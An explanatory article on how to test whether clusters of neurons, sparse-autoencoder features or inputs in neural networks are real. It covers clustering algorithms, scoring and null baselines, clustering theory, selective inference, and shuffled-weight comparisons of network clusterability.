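# Validating Clusters of Neurons, Features and Inputs in Neural Networks

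## What clustering a network's internals involves, and what a cluster can claim

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation, but a modern network has millions or billions of them, with no explanation of what they are for. Researchers therefore often summarise the network by sorting its neurons or features, or the inputs it processes, into clusters. A cluster is a group of items that an algorithm puts together because they are similar by a chosen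 measure.

Most clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any. An algorithm set to find five clusters will return five even from a shapeless cloud of points. The value of a clustering result therefore depends on how it was tested. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a philosophical study of how to judge explanations of neural networks, treats the clustering of inputs or activations as a primitive kind of explanation. Its merits are that researchers can make it simpler or finer by changing the number of clusters, and can check how well cluster membership predicts what the network does. But it gives no causes, so knowing which cluster an input falls into does not tell researchers how the network computes its answer.

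### Neurons, features and inputs

Neurons can be grouped by their weights or by their activity. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) groups them by weights. It turns a network into a graph in which each neuron is a node and each connection between adjacent layers is an edge, with a strength equal to the absolute value of its weight. A cluster is a set of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest, and finding it requires no input data. Grouping by activity means running the network on many inputs, recording the activations, and grouping the neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The two methods can give different clusters. For example, neurons in the same layer share no edge in the graph, yet their activity may be almost identical.

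Single neurons often make poor units of analysis. In a small language model (a network that predicts text), one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, an example from Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an overview by the AI company of that name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the model, an encoder turns $h$ into a longer list $z$, mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation

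$$\hat{h} = b + Dz,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and each column of $D$ is one direction. Training penalises two things, the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and the lack of sparsity in $z$. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an early demonstration from 2023, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

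These SAE features, and therefore clusters of them, may not be the variables the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is a different goal from recovering some true underlying structure.

Features, too, can be similar in two ways. Their dictionary entries can point in similar directions, which researchers measure by the cosine of the angle between them, or the features can tend to fire together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used both kinds of similarity on an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2b model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and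 counted how often each pair of features fired in the same block. They used these counts to compute how strongly each pair's firing was correlated, and clustered the features by those correlations. Then they clustered the same features by direction and compared the results.

Inputs are the third thing to cluster. Researchers may group them by the activations they cause, so that two sentences count as similar if they produce similar internal states. They may also group inputs by their gradients. An input's gradient lists how a small change in each weight would change the network's error on that input. If two inputs have similar gradients, the same weight changes would reduce the error on both, which suggests that the network handles them in the same way.

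### Five clustering algorithms

K-means and spectral clustering need the number of clusters, usually written $k$, in advance. Hierarchical clustering needs either that number or a distance at which to stop merging. Community detection and HDBSCAN need neither, though both have settings that affect how many clusters they find.

K-means treats every item as a point in space and looks for $k$ centres, or centroids. It picks $k$ starting points, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the centroids stop moving. Each round lowers the total squared distance from items to their centroids, $\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$. The result depends on the starting points, so users run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. *Clustering*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, notes that this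 measure suits round, compact groups but works poorly for elongated ones. Network activations have very many dimensions, and the guide also notes that distances in such spaces tend to become inflated.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at some height gives a grouping. Different methods define "closest" differently. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest members of two clusters, complete linkage the distance between the farthest, and average linkage the mean distance over all pairs. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the squared distances within clusters. Single linkage tends to give clusters of very uneven size, and Ward's method tends to give the most even sizes.

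Spectral clustering works on a graph. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the steps:

1. Build a similarity graph, with a matrix $W$ whose entry $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$.
2. Put each item's total similarity to all others on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the Laplacian $L = D - W$.
3. Take the eigenvectors of $L$ that belong to its $k$ smallest eigenvalues. Each item now has $k$ coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
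4. Run k-means on those coordinates.

The reason for the third step is clearest when the graph consists of exactly $k$ pieces with no links between them. In that case $L$ has exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero, and their eigenvectors are constant on each piece. All the items in a piece therefore get the same coordinates, and k-means can easily find the pieces. Weak links between the pieces make the coordinates vary slightly within each piece. A common variant rescales $L$ to approximate the division with the lowest normalized cut, a score that is low when connections are strong within groups and weak between them. Filan and colleagues used this variant with $k = 12$. The new coordinates sharpen whatever grouping there is, so a separation score can look better in them than in the original space.

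Community detection also starts from a graph, but looks for groups with more internal edges than chance would give. The usual score is modularity,

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{m_c}{m} - \gamma \left( \frac{K_c}{2m} \right)^{2} \right],$$

where $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $m_c$ is the number inside community $c$, and $K_c$ adds up the number of edges at each of its nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the community, and $(K_c/2m)^2$ is the share to expect if the edges ran at random between nodes that kept their number of edges. A higher value of the resolution parameter $\gamma$ gives more and smaller communities, so the user still influences the number without naming it. The popular Louvain algorithm moves single nodes between communities as long as the score rises, then shrinks each community to one node and starts over. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018),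 in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities hang together badly and up to 16% are not even connected inside. Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step before the shrinking, which can split a community again, and they proved that its communities are always connected.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones. For each point it finds the core distance, which is the distance to, for example, the fifth-nearest neighbour, and is large where points are sparse. It then replaces the distance between any two points with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. It links all points into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then removes the links one at a time, longest first, so that the tree breaks into pieces. Pieces below a minimum size count as noise, and the algorithm keeps the groups that persist over the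 widest range of densities. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) recommends the method as a default choice, partly because it can find clusters of different densities. HDBSCAN can also leave points out of every cluster and, if the settings allow it, put the whole dataset into one.

### What t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve

Many papers show clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods position high-dimensional data points in the plot, but they don't assign the points to clusters.

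t-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For point $i$, the probability of choosing point $j$ as a neighbour is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)$. The method tunes the width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then shifts the points about on the page until probabilities computed from their page positions match the original ones as closely as it can manage. Near neighbours dominate the result, and the plot is good at keeping them together. Earlier proofs show that well-separated round clusters in the data do come out as separate islands.

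Well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot do not imply well-separated clusters in the data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data shrinks every exponential above by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The plot therefore does not change, even though a large enough constant makes all the points nearly equidistant and leaves almost no gap between the clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this to build a dataset with essentially the same plot as a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells but far weaker clusters. They also proved that a t-SNE plot cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments the plots often placed distant outliers inside the clusters of ordinary points.

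UMAP likewise gives local distances priority over long-range ones. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced it, therefore describes it as a poor choice where large-scale structure matters most, and also lists as a weakness that it can find structure in noise, especially in small noisy samples. These weaknesses can affect clustering as well as illustrations. For example, the forum post *HDBSCAN is surprisingly effective at finding interpretable*… describes reducing SAE feature directions with UMAP before clustering them. Gaps that appear in such a pipeline may come from UMAP, and the only way to find out is to check in the original space.

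### Scoring a grouping

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates the data. For one point, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the score of the whole grouping is the average over all points. It runs from -1 to 1. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ scores 0.67, and a point midway between two clusters scores 0. There is no value above which clusters are "real". When k-means slices up a single featureless cloud, most points still lie nearer to their own slice than to the next, and the average comes out above zero.

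The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings of the same items, for example from two runs of an algorithm. It looks at pairs of items. The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. Since some agreement arises by chance, the ARI subtracts it:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]},$$

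where $E[\text{RI}]$ is the average agreement between random groupings with the same cluster sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and chance averages 0.

Suppose six items, A to F, are grouped once as {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and again as {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}. Of the 15 pairs, the first grouping puts 6 together and the second puts 3 together. Both put AB and EF together, and both keep 8 pairs apart, so they agree on 10 of the 15 pairs and RI = 0.67. If the groupings were unrelated, a random pair would be together in both with probability 6/15 × 3/15 = 0.08, and apart in both with probability 9/15 × 12/15 = 0.48. Chance alone would therefore give $E[\text{RI}]$ = 0.56, which is most of the observed agreement. The ARI is (0.67 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.24 when calculated from unrounded values.

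Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much an item's group in one clustering reveals about its group in the other. Like the ARI, it corrects for chance. Uncorrected versions of mutual information tend to rise with the number of clusters, regardless of how well the two clusterings agree. For the same six items, the AMI is about 0.23. Li and colleagues used it to compare their clusters based on firing with their clusters based on direction.

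### Null baselines and their p-values

To interpret a score, researchers compare it with a null baseline, which is the score the same analysis gives on data or a network from which they have removed the structure in question. Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of a trained network and shuffled the weights within each layer, so each copy had the same weights as the original but in different positions. They clustered every copy and counted how many scored at least as well as the original.

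If $r$ of $m$ null runs give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{m + 1}.$$

The added ones count the real result. If the trained network were one more shuffle, its score would be equally likely to take any of the $m + 1$ places in the ranking, and the formula gives the chance of ranking at least that high. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions the random draws must meet for the formula to be exact. Software that leaves out the ones can report an impossible p-value of zero, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) estimates that most published p-values from such tests are too low by about $1/m$.

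With 50 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, about 0.02, and reaching 0.001 takes 999 runs. A network that narrowly beats all 50 shuffles gets the same p-value as one that beats them by a wide margin, so Filan and colleagues also reported how many standard deviations separated the real score from the average shuffled score.

A small p-value rules out only the null hypothesis the researchers built. Li and colleagues shuffled the cluster labels from one of their groupings and remeasured the adjusted mutual information (AMI). Rejecting that null shows that features that fire together also tend to point in similar directions. It does not show that gaps separate the groups, because a smooth continuum of features could produce the same relation.

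### Four claims about a cluster

Papers that report clusters make up to four different claims about them, often without saying which.

| Claim | What it asserts | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Gaps set the cluster apart from its surroundings | A separation score against a null without gaps, such as a matched Gaussian (a single cloud with the same mean and covariance as the data) |
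| Reproducibility | The cluster returns on repetition | ARI or AMI between runs with new seeds (the numbers that fix an algorithm's random choices), samples or settings |
| Learned origin | Training produced the cluster | The same analysis on an untrained network, whose weights are still random |
| Use | The network's computation relies on the cluster | Lesions, which switch the group off, and steering, which changes its activity |

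Running a clustering method on a system whose true groups are known in advance tests the method more than any one cluster. Agreement with human labels is evidence about what a cluster means, which is a separate question.

A cluster can be reproducible even when no gap separates it from the rest of the data. *Clustering without clusters* (von Wegner and Hermann, 2026) shows this in research outside AI that sorts recordings of the brain's electrical activity into a few recurring states. The paper simulated four dynamical systems whose paths each trace a single connected shape, and ran k-means on 50 simulations of each from random starting conditions. The centroids fell in nearly the same places every time, far closer together than random points on the shape would be. A standard rule in the field for choosing the number of clusters, the median recommendation of seven criteria, gave values from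 four to eight, though the version tested cannot return fewer than four. HDBSCAN put each system into one cluster, and did the same with real recordings. K-means centroids recur because the shape of the data determines where the best cuts lie, even if the shape has no gaps.

A network can separate inputs into clusters without having learned to do so. If half of a set of photographs were taken at night and half at noon, they already form two groups by brightness, and a network with random weights will usually keep those groups apart. Interpretability scores have the same problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of sparse autoencoders fitted to trained models with ones fitted to models with random weights, in which the average scores were similar in several settings.

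Training may produce a group of features that closely tracks a concept but that no later part of the network uses. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a direction in a model's activations that combined a part that tracked a concept but had no connection to the output with a normally dormant part that did affect the output. Editing along that direction changed the model's answers through a route the model did not use before the edit, so even a successful intervention can mislead. The survey grades features firing together as weak evidence of a role in the computation and a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires tests of alternative pathways.

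A network can rely on a cluster that has no natural boundary. For example, a set of neurons might each respond to edges at one angle, with the angles spread evenly over the full range. K-means with $k = 4$ splits these neurons into four groups. Removing the group around the horizontal stops the network from detecting horizontal edges, so the group passes the lesion test. But the boundaries between the groups are arbitrary, and a new random seed may move them all. A lesion test can also miss a group that the network uses, because removing the group may change nothing if the network has another way to produce the same result.

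## What clustering theory proves about false and true clusters

The five algorithms described above differ in what they count as a cluster. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) sets out three properties that any clustering method should have, however it defines a cluster, and proves that no method can have all three.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

In Kleinberg's setting, a clustering method takes the distances between all pairs of at least two points and returns a grouping. His three conditions are:

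- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the distances are in metres or feet.
- **Richness.** Every possible grouping of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If distances inside the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the grouping does not change.

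Suppose a method meets all three conditions. By richness, some set of distances $d_1$ makes it put all the points in one group, and another set $d_0$ makes it put each point in its own group. Multiplying $d_0$ by a small enough number brings all its distances below the smallest distance in $d_1$, and by scale invariance the points stay in separate groups. But shrinking the distances inside the single group of $d_1$ can produce these same distances, so by consistency the points must also stay together, which is a contradiction.

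Kleinberg's stronger result is that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never return one grouping for some distances and a finer version of that grouping for others. Ruling out the two extreme groupings therefore does not avoid the impossibility.

Single linkage can satisfy any two of the conditions, depending on the rule for when to stop merging. It violates richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

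Critics find consistency the easiest condition to doubt. Suppose the left half of a round cluster is squeezed into one tight knot and the right half into another, so that distances inside the cluster only shrink. Consistency requires the method to keep the cluster whole, although most people would now see two clusters. Fixing the number of clusters $k$ in advance escapes the theorem because it drops richness, but it does not make every method consistent. If k-means with $k = 2$ has separated a large cluster from a small one, squeezing the large cluster into two knots can change the result, because separating the knots and attaching the small cluster to one of them can now give a lower sum of squared distances to the cluster centers.

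Ackerman and Ben-David replied in 2008 that the conflict disappears if the conditions apply to a score for groupings. Consistency then means that shrinking distances within the current groups and stretching distances between them must not lower the current grouping's score. Another grouping may still gain more from the same change and become the best. Ackerman and Ben-David gave several scores that meet all three conditions in this form.

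So the theorem does not rule out real clusters. In practice, users have to give up one of the properties it considers, and most give up richness by choosing $k$ themselves. Filan and colleagues, for example, found 12 clusters in each network because they set $k$ to 12.

### Why a wrong number of clusters can be stable

A popular way to choose $k$ is to cluster several samples of the data with each candidate value and keep the value whose groupings agree most across samples. The reasoning is that the algorithm has to split a true cluster when $k$ is too large and merge true clusters when $k$ is too small, and that which clusters it splits or merges will vary from sample to sample.

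Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that this reasoning fails when data are plentiful. They measured the distance between two groupings as one minus the plain Rand index, and called an algorithm stable if this distance, averaged over pairs of independent samples, goes to zero as the samples grow. They considered algorithms that always find the best value of their objective, which for k-means is the lowest total squared distance to the centroids. Such an algorithm is stable if the full distribution has a single best grouping, because with enough data the results from different samples all lie close to that grouping and therefore to each other. If the distribution has a symmetry that turns one best grouping into another, the algorithm is unstable. For k-means on distributions with finitely many possible points, Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007),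 in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, showed that stability depends only on the number of best solutions.

The true number of clusters does not appear in either result. Suppose there are three round clouds of points, two close together on the left and the third far to the right. With $k = 2$, k-means merges the two on the left every time, because any other division gives a much larger sum of squared distances to the cluster centers. The clustering is therefore stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. Points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, yet k-means cuts the line into $k$ equal pieces in nearly the same places for every sample, whatever $k$ is.

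K-means can be unstable even when $k$ is the correct number of clusters. One example is data with two groups, a round blob of points and an even ring of points around it. With $k = 2$, k-means can only divide the plane with a straight line, and because the data look the same when rotated, all angles of the line are equally good. Chance variation in the sample decides the angle, so two samples give different divisions.

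Small changes in the data can make a clustering stable or unstable. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál spread points evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and asked for three clusters. If both intervals hold the same share of the points, splitting either one is equally good, and k-means is unstable. If one interval holds slightly more, splitting that one is best, and k-means becomes stable even though three is still the wrong number of clusters. They prove similar results for spectral clustering. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so on this account nearly every $k$ should look stable once the sample is large enough. This matters for neural networks because researchers can record as many activations as they like.

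Two later lines of work soften this conclusion. Shamir and Tishby, in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, studied how fast the disagreement between samples shrinks as the samples grow. The disagreement multiplied by the square root of the sample size settles at a nonzero level that depends on $k$, so different values of $k$ remain distinguishable in samples of any size. If one value of $k$ is 100 times as unstable as another on this scale, a single comparison between two large samples ranks the two values wrongly at most about 14% of the time.

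The most stable number of clusters, $k$, can still be wrong. Shamir and Tishby drew points from three bell curves on a line. When the curves were well separated, $k = 3$ was the most stable, but when they were close enough together, $k = 2$ was more stable. The result was also $k = 2$ when the three curves were separate but one was much farther from the other two than they were from each other.

The other line of work drops the assumption that k-means always finds the best solution, since in practice it often stops at one that is only locally best. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) argues that this flaw makes stability more informative. Suppose the true clusters are well separated and a careful choice of starting points puts at least one centroid in each. The centroids then tend to stay in the clusters where they started. With the right $k$, every run ends in the same place. With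 one centroid too many, the result depends on which cluster received the extra one. For two well-separated bell curves and $k = 3$, k-means provably splits one curve in about half of the runs and the other curve in the rest. If $k$ is too small, the result can be stable or unstable. In von Luxburg's example with three clouds of points and $k = 2$, k-means nearly always merged the same pair when the clouds were equally large, but the merged pair varied when one cloud held 60% of the points.

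This argument for using stability to choose $k$ depends on k-means getting stuck in local optima. Restarting k-means many times and keeping the best run brings it closer to the idealised algorithm, which makes almost any $k$ look more stable. Researchers who study instability across seeds in real networks need to know whether it comes from the algorithm getting stuck or would also appear in the idealised algorithm.

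Stable clusters also don't necessarily have gaps between them. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that instability cannot be much larger than the share of points in a narrow band around the cluster boundaries, so high instability is evidence that the boundaries run through dense regions. However, they also built stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. Von Luxburg considers these counterexamples artificial, but the evenly filled line is a simple counterexample in large samples.

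### High modularity in random graphs

Modularity, the usual score in community detection, subtracts the value expected by chance for a grouping fixed in advance. But the algorithm fits its grouping to the graph, so even a modularity well above zero may not be evidence of structure.

Suppose a graph has 100 nodes and 200 edges placed at random. If someone divides the nodes into two equal halves before seeing the edges, about 99 edges will fall inside the halves, give or take 7. But there are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways to divide the nodes like this. The best of them keeps far more than 99 edges inside the halves, and a good search algorithm will find one almost as good.

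Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in 2004, by simulation and calculation, that random graphs can have high modularity for this reason, especially when each node has few edges. They concluded that a real network's modularity is evidence of communities only if it exceeds that of comparable random graphs.

Regular graphs without communities can have even higher modularity. Suppose 10,000 nodes form a ring, each connected to its two neighbours, and the ring is cut into 100 arcs of 100 nodes. The arcs contain 99% of the edges and the chance term is 1%, so modularity is 0.98. Yet the cuts could go anywhere, since every node has the same surroundings.

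Modularity can also miss communities that are there, a problem that Fortunato and Barthélemy described in 2007 as its resolution limit. Suppose $\ell$ edges connect communities $a$ and $b$. In the notation of the formula above, merging them changes modularity by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\ell}{m} - \gamma\,\frac{K_a K_b}{2m^2}.$$

When a single edge connects two communities and $\gamma = 1$, merging them raises the score if $K_a K_b < 2m$. Since $m$ counts all edges in the graph, including distant ones, whether the two communities stay separate depends on the size of the rest of the graph.

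For example, take groups of five nodes in which every node is linked to the other four, and join the groups in a ring by single edges. Each group has $K = 22$, and $22 \times 22 = 484$. With 20 groups in the ring, $2m = 440$, which is below 484, so merging neighbours lowers the score. With 30 groups, $2m = 660$, which is above 484, and merging neighbours in pairs raises the score from 0.876 to 0.888, although the groups themselves are unchanged. The Leiden algorithm's guarantee of connected communities does not prevent this, because a merged pair is connected. Raising $\gamma$ would keep these small groups apart, but it also makes the method more likely to break up large ones. In a graph of many thousands of SAE features, a large community may therefore be several small ones that modularity has merged.

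### Testing a difference on the data that defined the clusters

The search for the best grouping also invalidates ordinary significance tests. Researchers often cluster data and then test whether the clusters have different means. The usual tests assume that the groups were chosen independently of the data, but a clustering algorithm chooses groups because their values differ.

One can work out the size of the error by hand. Draw 1,000 points from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at the median. k-means with $k = 2$ makes almost the same split. The lower 500 points have a mean near −0.80 and the upper 500 a mean near 0.80, and the standard deviation within each half is near 0.60. The t-statistic divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

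$$t = \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/500 + 1/500}} \approx 42.$$

If the groups had been fixed in advance, $t$ would be above 2 or below −2 by chance about 5% of the time. A $t$ of 42 gives a p-value of practically zero, even though the data contain no clusters. More data make the error worse, because $t$ grows with the square root of the sample size. It would be about 13 with 100 points and over 130 with 10,000.

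Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same problem in 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 points in two dimensions and no structure. They divided each dataset into three clusters and tested whether a random pair differed. The standard test gave p-values that were far too small. The problem is well known in genetics, where researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Seurat, a widely used program for this work, prints a warning that such p-values need caution. Anyone who clusters activations and then reports that the clusters differ "significantly" in those activations makes the same mistake.

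Splitting the sample does not fix the test. In this approach, researchers find the clusters in one half of the data, assign each point in the other half to the cluster it resembles most, and test for a difference in the second half only. In the example above, the first half puts the boundary near 0. The 500 points in the second half then fall into groups below and above 0, with means again near −0.80 and 0.80 and a t-statistic of about 30. The test fails because each point's own value still decides its group, even though the boundary came from other data. Gao and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the test remains badly wrong after such a split.

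Researchers can also test clusters by measuring the same items again. For example, they can cluster neurons into two groups by their activity on one set of inputs, keep the assignments fixed, and compare the groups' activity on fresh inputs. Random noise in the first set then cannot create a difference in the second. However, if the neurons' preferences vary smoothly, the two groups will really differ on the fresh inputs even though no gap separates them.

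### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues correct the test by comparing the data only with datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. Their p-value is the probability, among those datasets, that the clusters' means would lie at least as far apart as observed if the true means were equal. This method, called selective inference, accounts for the fact that the hypothesis was chosen using the data.

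To make the calculation possible, they hold almost everything about the data fixed and vary only the distance $\phi$ between the two cluster means. Lowering $\phi$ pushes the two clusters together along the line between their means, and raising it pulls them apart. For each distance, the method works out whether the clustering algorithm would still return the same two clusters. If $S$ is the set of distances at which it would, the p-value is

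$$p = \Pr\left(\phi \geq \phi_{\text{observed}} \mid \phi \in S\right),$$

where $\phi$ follows the distribution it would have for groups fixed in advance. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the method from hierarchical clustering to k-means. In one of their examples the observed distance is 4.37, and k-means returns the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. The test then compares 4.37 only with distances above 3.59, whereas the ordinary test would compare it with everything from zero upwards.

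In the example with 1,000 normal points, this removes the false result. Neighbouring points near the median are about 0.0025 apart, so pushing the two halves together by a few thousandths moves some point across the boundary and changes the clusters. The set $S$ therefore begins just below the observed distance of 1.60, which is not unusual within that set.

The correction makes the test less likely to detect real differences, because it holds so much of the data fixed. The basic version also assumes that every item varies around its own mean with independent Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction and of known size. Gao and colleagues discuss the case in which that size is unknown, but activations of neurons and features fit the rest of the model poorly. SAE features, for instance, are zero on most inputs, and features that fire together are not independent. *Testing for a difference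 in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the test to one measured variable at a time, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends it to several clusters at once, both under related assumptions.

Even a valid rejection shows only that the average means of two groups differ. The model allows every item to have its own mean, so the items could lie along a smooth continuum, and with little noise the test would correctly detect a difference between the two ends. To test whether the groups are separate, researchers need a null hypothesis that describes all the items as one cloud without clusters.

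### The gap statistic and SigClust

Two well-known tests build such a cloud, cluster it the same way as the real data, and compare the results. Because the algorithm searches for a good grouping in both datasets, the search improves the artificial data's result as much as the real data's.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced the gap statistic in 2001 to choose the number of clusters. Let $W_k$ be the total squared distance from points to their centroids when there are $k$ clusters. This total falls as $k$ rises, with or without real clusters, so the question is whether it falls faster than it would in data without clusters. The method draws many reference datasets spread evenly over a box around the real data, clusters each one, and computes

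$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log W_k \text{ in the reference data} - \log W_k \text{ in the real data}.$$

The gap statistic then picks the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the gap for $k + 1$, allowing for random error in the simulation. Unlike the silhouette score, which is undefined for a single cluster, it can return $k = 1$. It returns 1 for the 1,000 normal points because splitting a bell curve in two divides $W$ by about 2.8, compared with 4 for an evenly filled line.

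The gap statistic uses an evenly filled box as its standard for data without clusters. This is a cautious choice for data on a line, because Tibshirani and colleagues proved that, among a broad class of single-peaked distributions, the uniform distribution is the most likely to produce false clusters in this test. They also showed that no single distribution is the most likely to do so in higher dimensions. For example, a ring of evenly spaced points has no gaps, but cutting it into quarters divides $W$ by about 5.3, compared with 4 for the square box around it. With enough points, the gap statistic therefore reports more than one cluster in the ring. It could report false clusters in activations that lie along a curve for the same reason.

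SigClust, which Liu, Hayes, Nobel and Marron published in 2008, tests whether a division into two clusters is better than expected from a single Gaussian. It scores the division by the share of the total squared spread that remains within the two clusters, so a lower score means a better division. It estimates the variances of the data, simulates many single Gaussians with those variances, splits each one with k-means, and counts how often the simulated score is at least as low as the real one. The 1,000 normal points and the simulated Gaussians both score about 0.36, so the division that produced a t-statistic of 42 is not significant under this test.

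SigClust assumes that a single cluster is Gaussian, so a small p-value means only that one Gaussian does not explain the division. An evenly filled line is not Gaussian. Splitting it in half leaves 0.25 of the variance within the halves, well below the 0.36 for a Gaussian, so with 1,000 points SigClust would report two clusters where the gap statistic would report one. In high dimensions the test also needs good estimates of many variances from limited data. The same kind of comparison with a Gaussian later cast doubt on a prominent set of depression subtypes.

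A large p-value from SigClust does not prove that two groups are the same either. Liu, Thennavan and colleagues (2021) ran SigClust on pairs of mouse cell clusters in *MultiK*, a method for choosing the number of clusters in gene-activity data. The division between B cells and T cells was not significant under SigClust, although they are distinct types of immune cell.

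## Neuron groups compared with shuffled networks

The gap statistic and SigClust compare data points with random data that has no clusters. Researchers who group neurons by their weights have a graph instead of points, so they need a graph without groups for comparison. Filan and colleagues made one by shuffling each network's weights, and they made this comparison for small image classifiers and large published ones.

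### The normalized cut

In a multi-layer perceptron, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the graph's nodes are neurons and its edges are the absolute values of the weights. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each holding one filter's output for the whole image. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights connecting them.

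Spectral clustering divides the nodes into $k = 12$ groups, $X_1$ to $X_{12}$. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of the grouping is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the summed edge strength of all its neurons, so edges inside the group count twice. Each term is the share of the group's connection strength that leads outside it. The n-cut therefore lies between 0 and $k$, and dividing it by $k$ gives the average share. Before training, the perceptrons in the study had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's connection strength led outside it.

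Filan and colleagues call a network more clusterable in the absolute sense when its n-cut is lower. But a network can have a low n-cut just because many of its weights are zero or because a few are very large. They therefore also measure relative clusterability by comparing the network with 50 copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Filan and colleagues trained small perceptrons with a penalty meant to make them clusterable. Before any weights were removed, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.93, compared with 10.02 for networks trained without the penalty. But their shuffled copies averaged 8.14, and only 1 of the 10 networks had a lower n-cut than all its copies.

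### A network of four neurons

A network with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D, shows what the shuffle can and cannot detect. Its four weights are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If the 0.9 weights join A to C and B to D, every neuron has a total connection strength of 1, and the best two groups are {A, C} and {B, D}. Each group has a volume of 2, and the edges between the groups have a total strength of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

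Now suppose both strong weights leave A. The best division puts B, which has only weak connections, in a group by itself. All of B's connection strength leads out of its group, so B contributes 0.2/0.2 = 1. The other three neurons have a volume of 3.8 and contribute 0.2/3.8, for a total of about 1.05.

Two strong weights can be placed among four positions in six ways. In two of them, the strong weights join separate pairs of neurons, and the n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, the strong weights share a neuron, and the n-cut is 1.05. One third of all shuffles therefore reach 0.2, so the neatly grouped network has a p-value of about 0.33. No arrangement of these weights has a lower n-cut, so a network this small cannot score significantly better than its shuffles.

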